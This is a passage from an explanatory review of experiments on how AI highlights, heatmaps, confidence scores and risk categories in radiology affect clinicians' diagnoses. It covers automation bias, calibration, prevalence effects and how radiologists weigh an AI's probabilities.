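Detection fell in every row of the table, including those where the software used marks. Highlights therefore do not prevent this kind of error, although neither mammography experiment tested whether readers would have missed even more cancers with a plain "normal" label. The table also cannot show which display is safest, because the cancers differed greatly in how hard they were to detect.

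In Taib's study, readers judged normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked more accurately when they saw the false marks. AuntMinnie reports that their specificity on these 14 cases was 21% unaided and 39% with the marks shown (p = 0.004). On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. With AI, the screen showed three false marks, and only two readers marked anything.

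Low scores may partly explain the odd result that false marks led readers to raise fewer false alarms. The software displayed any finding that scored at least 10%, and the three false marks on that mammogram scored 35%, 35% and 10%. A reader who was already worried about the area might have taken scores this low as reassurance. If so, readers rejected the marks because the software rated them as weak, and they might not reject a false mark that scored 90%.

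Another possibility is that the readers became less willing to call anyone back in the session with AI. They would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, without any change in their ability to tell women with cancer from women without it. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found this pattern across a whole set of mammograms. Breast radiologists read images from 379 women with cancer and 379 without, first unaided and six weeks later with a commercial AI. For each woman, the AI gave a positive or negative result and marked places on the image.

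With the AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Without it, the radiologists had been recalling far more healthy women than in normal screening, perhaps because they noticed how many of the cases had cancer. The AI used a threshold suited to screening, where cancer is rare, so it moved them closer to their usual caution about recalls. Radiologists differed in how readily they dropped a correct positive result after wrong AI advice, and this also depended on the type and number of signs of cancer in the image.

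A general shift of this kind could explain at least some of the losses on the unmarked cancers in Taib's study. The readers also made slightly fewer eye fixations on those cancers with the AI than without it, so the missing marks may have led them to search less. Cancers that the AI had marked correctly would be a clearer test. If readers had simply become more reluctant to recall women, they should have been more hesitant about those cancers too.

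### A box or a similar case?

Bernstein's AI gave one of only two labels. A larger experiment, led by Johns Hopkins computer scientists Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, tested highlights on specific diagnoses, which can be wrong in more ways. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes the study, which included 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Most of the 220 participants were still in training.

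Each physician read eight chest radiographs on a website. They saw the patient's history and the image first, and then advice from a simulated AI. They could accept the advice, modify it or reject it. Six of the eight pieces of advice were correct and two were wrong. All the advice included a diagnosis and a stated confidence between 65% and 94%, but the physicians received one of two kinds of explanation:

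- a local explanation, which put boxes around the parts of the radiograph that supported the diagnosis
- a global explanation, which showed a typical example of the same diagnosis from another patient, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar

| | Right diagnosis when the AI was right | Right diagnosis when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar case | 85.3% | 26.1% |

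Boxes clearly helped physicians accept correct advice, plausibly because a box shows what the AI found in this patient, while an example from another patient leaves the physician to find the matching feature. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points lower with boxes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 429 answers were to wrong advice, and treating them as independent gives a rough 95% range from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. Boxes could therefore do moderate harm or bring a small benefit when the AI is wrong.

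Whether physicians did better with boxes or with a similar case varied from one AI error to another. When the AI diagnosed pneumonia on a normal radiograph, 6 of 28 physicians shown boxes gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 shown a similar case. When it mistook a rib fracture for a lung nodule, 6 of 27 were right with boxes and 2 of 31 with a similar case. These numbers are too small to support conclusions about particular diseases, but boxes may help on some errors and mislead on others, which an overall average could hide.

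When the advice was wrong, roughly three-quarters of the physicians' answers were wrong too. This figure doesn't measure overreliance, because the physicians gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice and some of the cases were difficult. Even with correct advice, only about half of the physicians identified the rib fracture, so many would presumably have missed it without the AI.

### Did the boxes make physicians less careful?

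Prinster and Mahmood's team also measured "simple trust", which combines how closely a physician's final diagnosis matched the AI's advice with how quickly the physician reached it. Quick agreement scores highest. Boxes raised the score whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers took this as a warning that boxes could encourage physicians to rely on the AI without checking it. Paul Yi, one of the senior authors, told RSNA that relying too much on the computer is a problem "because AI is not always right".

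The evidence that physicians checked less with boxes is weaker than the name of the measure suggests. When the advice was wrong, physicians spent about 20 seconds on it if they saw boxes and 24 seconds if they saw a similar case. But checking a boxed area on an open radiograph should take less time than comparing two radiographs, so a physician could be equally careful with both displays and still finish sooner with the boxes. To tell efficient checking from careless acceptance, researchers would need to know what physicians looked at, or to find that boxes clearly led them to make more errors.

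The researchers drew tighter boxes when the AI's stated confidence was 80% or more and looser ones when it was lower, which complicates the comparison because physicians who saw a higher number also saw a more exact location. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than on similar cases without them only if the stated confidence was low, while the other physicians benefited only if it was high. Perhaps the non-radiologists needed a confident AI to persuade them, while the radiologists could use even a loose box to find the abnormality themselves.

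This doesn't show that either group used the confidence well, because the researchers had assigned the percentages at random. Advice shown with 90% confidence was no more likely to be right than advice shown with 70%, so following the higher numbers more often would not have improved the physicians' accuracy.

Every participant received some kind of explanation, so the experiment also cannot show whether a box is better than no explanation. An earlier study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich made this comparison. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, physicians in internal and emergency medicine read chest radiographs significantly better with the AI's annotations, while radiologists improved only slightly. This result is for correct advice, so it is evidence that annotations can reduce underreliance,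 but it doesn't show what effect they have when the AI is wrong.

### Heatmaps on mammograms

The most favourable evidence for highlights comes from a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. In the first session they read without AI. In the second, an AI suggested a category for how suspicious each mammogram looked, on a scale like the standard BI-RADS. In the third, the same kind of advice came with a heatmap, a saliency map made with Grad-CAM.

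The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions up or down by one category and measured two ways this could mislead radiologists. They recorded automation bias when a radiologist saw the wrong advice before deciding and followed it. They recorded anchoring when a radiologist decided correctly first, then changed the answer to match the wrong advice.

| | AI category alone | AI category and heatmap |
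|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Anchoring, advice shown second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists had the largest drop in automation bias, from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even the most experienced pair made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with heatmaps. Each group had only two people, so the comparison by experience is weak evidence about junior and senior radiologists in general.

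The order of the sessions raises the same doubt as in Bernstein's experiment. The radiologists saw the heatmaps last, on mammograms they had already read twice, so they knew the images better by then. They had also spent a whole session with an AI whose advice was often slightly wrong, and may have learned to follow it less. Either change could have reduced bias even if the heatmaps had no effect.

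It is also unclear how a heatmap would help a radiologist notice a one-category error. Suppose the AI marks the right lesion but labels it "suspicious" when "probably benign" would be correct. The heatmap shows that the AI marked the right place, but not whether the higher category is correct. A heatmap centred on a real lesion could even make the wrong category more believable.

If the researchers changed the category but left the original heatmap in place, the two would sometimes have disagreed, which could have exposed the error. A radiologist who saw a strongly coloured lesion with a reassuring category might have become suspicious. A real AI error would not necessarily give this clue, because the same faulty calculation would produce both the category and the heatmap. The experiment could therefore overstate how much heatmaps would protect against AI errors in a clinic.

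Some of the measured bias may also have been ordinary disagreement. Radiologists often differ by one category on the same mammogram, so a radiologist who saw the advice first might have chosen the altered category anyway. Such coincidences should be equally common with and without heatmaps, so they cannot explain the fall from 36.1% to 17.8%. But they make 36.1% a doubtful measure of how often the AI's advice changed a radiologist's choice.

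### How large was the reduction?

The raw counts suggest that heatmaps cut automation bias by about half, but the study's statistical model gives a smaller effect. With the category alone, 65 of 180 decisions were biased (36.1%), compared with 32 of 180 (17.8%) with heatmaps. These counts give an odds ratio of about 0.38, meaning the odds of a biased decision with heatmaps were 0.38 times the odds without them. The model's adjusted odds ratio was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which would reduce bias from 36.1% to about 24%.

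Adjusting for differences between readers and cases should not normally produce this gap, because the same six radiologists read the same mammograms in both conditions. A model that adjusts for these differences also tends to move the odds ratio further from 1, but this one moved it closer. It probably included other variables or counted the readings differently.

The narrow confidence interval also suggests this. On the logarithmic scale statisticians use for odds ratios, it is about half as wide as 360 independent readings would give. Halving the width usually takes about four times as much data, although comparing the same readers and cases can also make an estimate more precise. Both calculations show less bias with heatmaps, but the size of the reduction depends on which one is right. Neither can remove the effect of always showing the heatmaps last.

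Another experiment on mammograms, the pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no such benefit. Some radiologists could consult heatmaps and numerical information about the case as well as the AI's suggestion, but the size of errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. When the suggestion was wrong, the chance of a wrong diagnosis was 72%. The radiologists used the numbers sparingly but opened the heatmap often, frequently before looking at the AI's suggestion, so looking at a heatmap was evidently not enough to protect them from wrong advice.

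### Why do the results conflict?

The conflicting results correspond more closely to differences in the design of the experiments. The type of image does not explain the conflict, because there are favourable and neutral results for both chest radiographs and mammograms. The type of highlight, box or heatmap, does not explain it either.

| | Separate groups saw different displays | The same readers saw the highlight last |
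|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs, boxes | Prinster and Mahmood: no clear difference when the AI was wrong | Bernstein: fewer missed cancers, no clear change in false alarms |
| Mammograms, heatmaps | Pilot study: no significant difference in errors | Pesapane: about half as many biased decisions in the raw counts |

In both experiments that favoured highlights, the radiologists had already read the same images in earlier sessions, and the session with highlights always came last. Highlights had no clear benefit in experiments where a separate group used each display, so that no display gained an advantage from practice. This suggests that practice produced at least part of the apparent protection against following a wrong AI.

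Four experiments cannot prove this, and they differ in other ways. Radiologists vary in skill, so comparing separate groups is less precise and could have missed a real benefit. Prinster and Mahmood also compared boxes with another explanation, whereas Bernstein and Pesapane added a highlight to advice that had none. If boxes and similar cases both helped physicians reject wrong advice, or both misled them, the comparison would show little difference. An experiment could settle this by showing readers the same wrong advice with and without a highlight, in random order, and asking them for a location as well as a decision.

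The effect of a highlight probably also depends on the type of error. A highlight lets an expert check a particular place for something suspicious, so it should help most when the AI has marked something the expert can recognise as harmless. It helps much less when the AI finds a real lesion but grades or names it wrongly. *Augmentation or erosion?* by Dratsch and colleagues shows in a mammography experiment that wrong grades are persuasive even without a highlight.

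Readers' own accounts fit the idea that a highlight can make some readers look again and merely reassure others, though people don't always know what influenced them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. Some had changed the category because the AI highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and about as many because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence and not the category, the main reason was trust in the AI.

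Changing the design of the highlight can't directly help readers find cancers that the software misses, because the software doesn't highlight them. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers in the study with ten NHS readers suggested that manufacturers prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They also warned against showing more marks, because of the extra reading time. These aims conflict for a given model, since a lower threshold for marking leaves fewer cancers unmarked but adds false marks for readers to check.

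## What does a numeric score mean, and do experts use it correctly?

A highlight often comes with a numeric score, which could mean several things. A radiologist who sees "90%" beside a mark may assume that the patient has a 90% chance of disease. But suppose software reads a chest radiograph, answers either "normal" or "abnormal", and prints "90%" next to its answer.

| What the number is | What "90%" means |
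|---|---|
| Raw model score | The model's output was 0.90 on its own scale. It ranks this image above one that scored 0.80, but corresponds to no particular frequency of disease |
| Calibrated probability of disease | Of 100 patients who get this number, about 90 have the disease |
| Probability that the AI's answer is right | Of 100 answers with this number, about 90 are correct |
| Predictive value | In a given population, 90% of all results of this kind are correct |

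A 90% probability of disease is the same as a 90% probability of being right when the software answers "abnormal", but when it answers "normal", a 90% chance of being right means a 10% chance of disease. A radiologist who confused the two in the second case would get the patient's risk wrong by a factor of nine.

A raw score can look just like a probability, as Lunit's percentages do. A predictive value is a real frequency, but it is the same for every patient with the same kind of result.

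### When does 70% mean 70%?

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the patients given a 70% probability of disease have it. Many models are overconfident. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when the actual frequency of rain is only 70%, and note that modern neural networks are known for this kind of error.

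To measure the mismatch, researchers sort the cases into bins with similar probabilities. For each bin they calculate the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over all bins of (cases in the bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

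The published formula uses the AI's confidence in its answer and the share of answers that are correct. For a probability of disease, the share of patients with the disease takes the place of the share of correct answers. Here is an invented example with 100 radiographs:

| Average stated probability | Radiographs | With disease | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 |
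| 50% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the stated probabilities are off by 10 percentage points on average.

Developers can often correct this without retraining the model. In the example, they could show 30% wherever the model gives 50%, and 70% wherever it gives 90%. The ECE on these cases would fall to zero, and the AUC would not change because the patients would stay in the same order. Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression, a method of this kind that converts scores to observed frequencies without reversing the order of any two cases. It cut the ECE of their rain model from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%.

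A low ECE does not make a score useful. In the example, 28 of the 100 patients have the disease, so software that printed "28%" on every radiograph would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone decide which patients are ill. A good score must be calibrated and must also separate sick patients from healthy ones.

### Why a positive result means less in screening

A numeric score that is accurate in one hospital can be badly wrong in another, because the correct score depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads images from 10,000 patients.

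| | Half have the disease | 6 in 1,000 have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 5,000 | 60 |
| Correct positive results | 4,500 | 54 |
| False alarms | 500 | 994 |
| Positive results that are correct | 90% | 5.2% |
| Negative results that are correct | 90% | 99.9% |

The software makes errors at the same rate in both populations. But when disease is rare, there are so many healthy patients that even a 10% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are cancers to find. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting patients:

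Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With a prevalence of 0.006, this is 0.0054 ÷ (0.0054 + 0.0994), or about 5%.

Bayes' rule is often easier to use with odds. A positive result is nine times as likely in a patient with the disease (90%) as in a patient without it (10%), so its likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the odds of disease before the result by 9 gives the odds after it. In the screening population, odds of 6 to 994 become 54 to 994, which is again a probability of about 5%.

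Probabilities for individual patients change with prevalence too. Suppose developers calibrate a model on images from patients, half of whom have the disease, and the model gives one patient a 62% probability of having it. If a screening clinic where 6 in 1,000 patients have the disease uses the model without adjusting it, the correct probability for a patient with the same score is about 1%. (This assumes that sick patients' images look the same in both places, as do healthy patients' images.) The screen would still display 62%, and nothing in the image would reveal the mistake.

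### "High confidence" at 38%

Correct predictive values can look strange when most findings are harmless. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a 2024 experiment, Lotte Ewals and colleagues showed such values to 20 participants from seven Dutch hospitals (16 radiologists, a nuclear radiologist and three residents). The AI marked nodules on CT scans, classified each as benign or malignant, and gave a predictive value for the classification. A bar icon beside the value indicated low, medium or high confidence.

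The AI's score was the chance that its classification was right, so a high score meant a high chance of cancer for a nodule it classified as malignant but a low chance for one it classified as benign. The last column below converts every score to the chance of cancer.

| AI's classification | Icon | Number on screen | Chance that the nodule is malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | High | More than 0.99 | Under 1% |
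| Benign | Medium | 0.97 | 3% |
| Benign | Low | 0.94 | 6% |
| Malignant | Low | 0.25 | 25% |
| Malignant | Medium | 0.30 | 30% |
| Malignant | High | 0.38 | 38% |

When the AI had "high" confidence that a nodule was malignant, it was still wrong 62% of the time. This is because malignant nodules are so much rarer than benign ones that false alarms outnumber cancers even among the AI's strongest positive results. The icon correctly shows that 0.38 is the AI's highest confidence in malignancy. A 38% chance of cancer is also serious, more than six times the risk of a nodule that the AI called benign with low confidence.

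A radiologist could easily misread this display in either direction. One who relies on the word "malignant" and the full icon may think cancer is likely. Another may see that 0.38 is below one half, conclude that the AI is probably wrong, and dismiss a nodule that needs follow-up. An icon's meaning also depends on the label, since a low-confidence "benign" was right 94% of the time and a high-confidence "malignant" only 38%.

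The participants also had to convert the AI's figures for individual nodules into a chance of malignancy for the whole patient. The AI found between one and five nodules on each scan. If a patient had two nodules with independent risks of 25% and 30%, the chance that at least one was malignant would be 47.5%. Few people would work this out in their heads while reading a scan.

Each participant read seven scans, first without the AI and then with it. After seeing the AI's results, participants changed their estimate of malignancy in 32 of 140 assessments, raising it in 24. Their confidence in the estimate changed in 50 assessments, rising in 42. They gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 assessments without the AI and in 100 with it.

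None of this shows whether the participants understood the numbers, because they all saw the same kind of predictive value and icon. The experiment varied the introductory tutorial and the explanation. Half the participants also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its diameter and the shape of its margins. Trust in the AI fell in this group (p = 0.02), and some participants said that nodules with similar features had received different predictions. Some mismatch was likely, because two radiologists had written the lists by hand. The lists did not describe how the AI reached its predictions. To test the score, researchers could give one group the predictive values and another the chance of malignancy on a single scale, as in the last column of the table.

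### Do clinicians become more careful when the number is low?

An expert who uses a score well should question an uncertain result more than a strong one. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, looked for this behaviour in 28 clinicians in the United States who work in breast cancer care. About 60% were radiologists and 18% oncologists. They classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, with ten images in each of five conditions:

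- no AI
- the AI's answer
- the answer and a probability for each of the three diagnoses
- the same, with the suspected tumour highlighted
- the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked in the highlight

The AI was 81% accurate. Its answer was the diagnosis with the highest probability, so that probability was its confidence that the answer was right. Rezaeian and colleagues classed confidence below 90% as low, and compared low and high confidence with the condition in which clinicians saw an answer without a number.

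| | Answer without a number | Change with low confidence | Change with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | 3.03 | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI (five-point scale) | 3.22 | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Time to diagnose (no unit given) | 0.26 | +0.13 (p = 0.009) | −0.01 (p = 0.818) |
| Correct diagnoses | 73.8% | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |

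When the AI's confidence was low, the clinicians trusted it and agreed with it a little less, and they took longer. High confidence had no clear effect on trust, agreement or time, although the paper's abstract says it substantially increased trust.

The paper also reports that high confidence made diagnoses slightly less accurate because clinicians relied on the AI too much. Rezaeian and colleagues repeated the claim in the 2026 journal version. But the figures behind it look like a misprint. A fall of 1.5 points with high confidence is listed as statistically significant, while a fall of 8.7 points with low confidence is listed as far from significant. Both could be true only if the margin of error were about 30 times as wide for low confidence as for high confidence, and in the other three rows of the table the two margins are almost equal.

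Swapping the two p-values would make the margins match in the last row too, and the significant result would then be an 8.7-point fall in accuracy when the AI's confidence was low. Swapping the two changes in accuracy would also make the margins match, but the 8.7-point fall would then be for high confidence. The published numbers don't show which correction is right. A fall at low confidence is easier to explain, since an AI's confidence is often low on images that clinicians also find difficult. Either way, the evidence for overreliance is weak, because the clinicians did not clearly agree with the AI more when its confidence was high, and the analysis did not separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

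Difficult images could also explain why clinicians were slower and less trusting when confidence was low, since they might have hesitated over the same images without seeing any number. Every clinician saw the answers without numbers first, which adds to the uncertainty. An experiment could isolate the number's effect by showing the same image and answer with different percentages, as Prinster and Mahmood's team did when they assigned confidence levels at random.

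It is also unclear how much the clinicians should have changed their behaviour. If the AI was overconfident, an answer at 95% may have deserved little more trust than an answer at 80%. The paper reports the AI's accuracy but not its calibration, so it cannot show whether the clinicians' trust followed the AI's true chance of being right.

### How radiologists combine an AI probability with their own reading

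An expert who knows exactly what a probability means still has to combine it with what they see in the image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists did this with chest radiographs from 324 patients. The study first appeared in 2023, and its AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019, so the AI's performance is only of historical interest.

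The radiologists read radiographs with and without the AI's results, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each abnormality, and the radiologists used a slider to give their own. They also decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference answers, so accuracy means agreement with them. The main analysis covers two broad kinds of abnormality, one affecting the lungs and the other the heart and the centre of the chest.

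The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's probabilities with the radiologists' own reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. But when the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and combined them with their own judgment, they were no more accurate on average than without AI, even though the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

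The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability made the radiologists more accurate when that probability was below 20%, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, and harmed those who had been confident that there was no abnormality.

### How far were they from Bayes' rule?

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. They used logarithms of odds, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

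log odds after seeing the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's result + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

Under Bayes' rule, the weight on the AI's result (b) and the weight on the radiologist's own reading (d) are both 1. In the version of the model that fitted the data best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own reading nearly its full weight but gave the AI's result only about a quarter of its full weight.

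For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 30%, and the AI's result has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the AI's evidence is independent of what the radiologist saw, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 79%. With the weights estimated in the study, it rises to only 46%. A radiologist who follows up whenever disease is more likely than not would do so for this patient at 79% but not at 46%.

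Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. It explains why the radiologists gained so little from the AI, but not why they sometimes did worse with it. A radiologist who adjusts an assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, misses some of the benefit but should still do no worse than without the AI.

The harm probably comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of the abnormality at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the abnormality, because it is three times the usual rate. A radiologist who treated it as separate evidence would go up from 50% to 59%, even with the low weight of 0.26. But the AI's figure may come from the same faint shadow. If so, it adds no new reason for suspicion,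 and since it is lower than the radiologist's own estimate, the right response may be to go down.

As this explanation predicts, the radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although Bayes' rule would have lowered them. Models without double counting could not reproduce this. Those models also produced different values for b, up to 0.53, but in every version the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading.

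Advising radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the low weight they give it, but would worsen their double counting of evidence they share with it. An on-screen probability doesn't help with the double counting, because it doesn't show how much of the AI's evidence the radiologist has already taken into account.

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's numbers meant. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's performance and saw its output on 50 example radiographs, which is too few to learn how often patients with a score such as 40% have the disease. They may have combined the evidence sensibly given what they believed about the AI. If so, their errors are not evidence of a fixed limit on human judgement, and better information about the score might help.

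This matters for the study's main recommendation, which is to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a radiologist with AI would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Results also varied a lot around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with AI. Every radiologist who had AI help saw probabilities, so only a direct comparison could show whether another display format would have worked better.

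### Does better calibration change decisions?

If people misjudge probabilities, improving a model's calibration may not improve their decisions much. Nizri and colleagues tested this with lay participants in the United States. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the model's estimate that the borrower would repay it. Separate groups saw the original probabilities, calibrated probabilities, or probabilities adjusted for how people perceive them.

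Calibration alone barely changed participants' trust or the correlation between their decisions and the model's probabilities. Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk in which people treat very small probabilities as larger than they are and very large ones as smaller. If people respond to "90%" as though it meant 80%, the software can display "90%" when the true probability is 80%. In both experiments, this adjustment made participants' decisions follow the probabilities more closely but did not raise reported trust.

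The lack of an effect from calibration is less surprising given that calibration keeps the cases in almost the same order. Someone who becomes more willing to cancel as the number rises will show a similar correlation with either set of numbers. Calibration should matter most to a person who acts once the risk passes a threshold, and a correlation is a poor way to detect that effect. For example, a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk is above 10% would biopsy patients whose true risk was 5% if the software showed 15% for them.

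A higher correlation also means only that people followed the model more closely, not that they made better decisions. Exaggerating the AI's probabilities to compensate for radiologists who give it a quarter of the weight it deserves would mislead any radiologist who took the number at face value. It would also worsen the errors of those who count the same evidence twice.

Adding probabilities doesn't always improve lay people's decisions either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that showing probabilities with the AI's answer did not make people significantly more accurate than showing the answer alone, on either visual puzzles or logic questions.

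### Can the AI's confidence change a person's own?

A person can compare an AI's confidence score with their own confidence and follow whichever of them is more confident. This works only if the person's confidence is independent of the AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this independence in *As Confidence Aligns*, with 270 lay participants in the United States. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation, and rated their confidence in each judgement. They made 40 judgements alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone.

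In the middle stage, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence after giving their own. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. Participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's during this stage. After the AI was removed, their confidence moved partly back but remained closer to the AI's than at the start. Both shifts were modest, at 0.42 and 0.30 standard deviations.

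The participants' accuracy did not improve along with their confidence. Without the AI they were right only about 64% of the time. A participant whose confidence rose from 70% to 80% would therefore become more overconfident, even though 80% was the right figure for the AI. A participant whose confidence fell from 90% to 80% would become better calibrated. No group worked without AI throughout, so practice could account for some of the change in confidence.

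When participants learned after each judgement whether they had been right, their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and by the final stage it was no longer clearly different from its starting level (p = 0.092). Without feedback, the shift lasted. This could matter for radiologists, who may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out.

It is still uncertain whether experts' confidence shifts in the same way. The participants in Ewals's experiment usually became more confident after seeing the AI's results, but the study did not test whether their confidence moved towards the AI's level. An experienced radiologist may have a more stable sense of their own accuracy than someone who has just learned to guess incomes. If that sense did shift, the radiologist could gain less from AI. In a 2026 analysis by Martin, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who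 judged their own accuracy better gained more from seeing the AI's probabilities.

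## Is a category better or worse than a graded signal?

Many products avoid the problems of a numeric score by showing only a category, such as "abnormal" or "high risk". The category hides how strong the signal was, and the developer's threshold fixes the balance between misses and false alarms. A radiologist who sees only the category can't choose a different balance for a patient with a strong family history of cancer.

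A study by Milch and colleagues, reported in Imaging Technology News (2025), shows how much an AI's results depend on the threshold between negative and positive. The AI sorted screening mammograms by risk, and the researchers calculated its results twice, first counting the intermediate band as negative and then as positive.

| What counts as a positive result | Cancers caught | Women recalled |
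|---|---|---|
| AI: elevated risk only | 74.4% | 14.0% |
| AI: elevated or intermediate risk | 94.0% | 41.8% |
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% |

With a two-way display, the developer would have to count the intermediate band as either positive or negative. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, counting it as positive would find about one more cancer and recall 278 more women per 1,000. The name "intermediate risk" is also misleading. The band contains about 28% of the women but only 20% of the cancers, so a woman in it is less likely to have cancer than the average woman in the study.

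### The case for categories

A doctor eventually has to decide whether to recall the patient, so someone must set a threshold on the score. A developer who has tested the software on thousands of patients may choose a better threshold than a radiologist who has to guess what a score of 40 means. Radiologists already report many findings on category scales, and an AI category on the same scale is quick to read and easy to compare with their own. A category also avoids false precision. Showing a 62% chance of disease for one patient and 60% for another suggests a difference that few models can reliably detect.

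*Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) argues that a few risk bands often show a model's clinical usefulness more clearly than a continuous score does, because researchers can measure how common the disease is in each band. Validating a continuous score may take a large sample and a lot of work on calibration, discrimination and clinical decisions. This argument supports bands with a measured risk more strongly than a bare "abnormal", which combines patients whose risks may be very different.

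### Coloured rings and yes-or-no rings

Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2016) compared categorical and graded signals directly, in three experiments with untrained observers. Each display showed six patches of coloured dots, and at most one was a target. Targets were slightly redder than the other patches, but the colours overlapped, so the observers often couldn't be sure. They clicked on the patch that looked most like a target and rated their certainty on a six-point scale.

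A simulated CAD system gave participants extra evidence. In the yes-or-no version, a grey ring appeared around any patch whose CAD signal passed a threshold. In the graded version, every patch had a ring whose colour ran from grey to turquoise as the signal grew stronger.

The researchers set the quality of the CAD using d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone or something separates targets from non-targets. It is the distance between the average signal from each group, in standard deviations, and can be calculated from two rates:

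d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A system that marks 80% of targets and 5% of other patches has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. One that marks 95% of targets and 20% of other patches has the same d′. The two systems separate targets from other patches equally well, but the first has a higher threshold for marking a patch.

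| Experiment | Observers | Displays with a target | Effect of the graded signal on AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50% | Better than yes-or-no rings (p = 0.017) |
| 2 | 12 | 50% or 10% | Better than rings with the low threshold (p < 0.03), not clearly better than rings with the high one (p = 0.10) |
| 3 | 15 | 50% | Better than yes-or-no marks (p = 0.02) |

The main results use the AUC because d′ assumes that signals from targets and non-targets vary equally, which they did not in these data. In the first experiment, the graded rings took no longer to use than the yes-or-no rings, which counts against the argument that categories are faster to use.

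The second experiment tested whether a better threshold would remove the graded signal's advantage. It compared the two systems in the d′ example, and observers did about equally well with either. The graded signal kept a small advantage over the yes-or-no rings as a whole (p = 0.04), which was similar for common and rare targets. But it didn't solve the problem of rare targets. When targets appeared only a tenth of the time, observers missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms with every kind of display.

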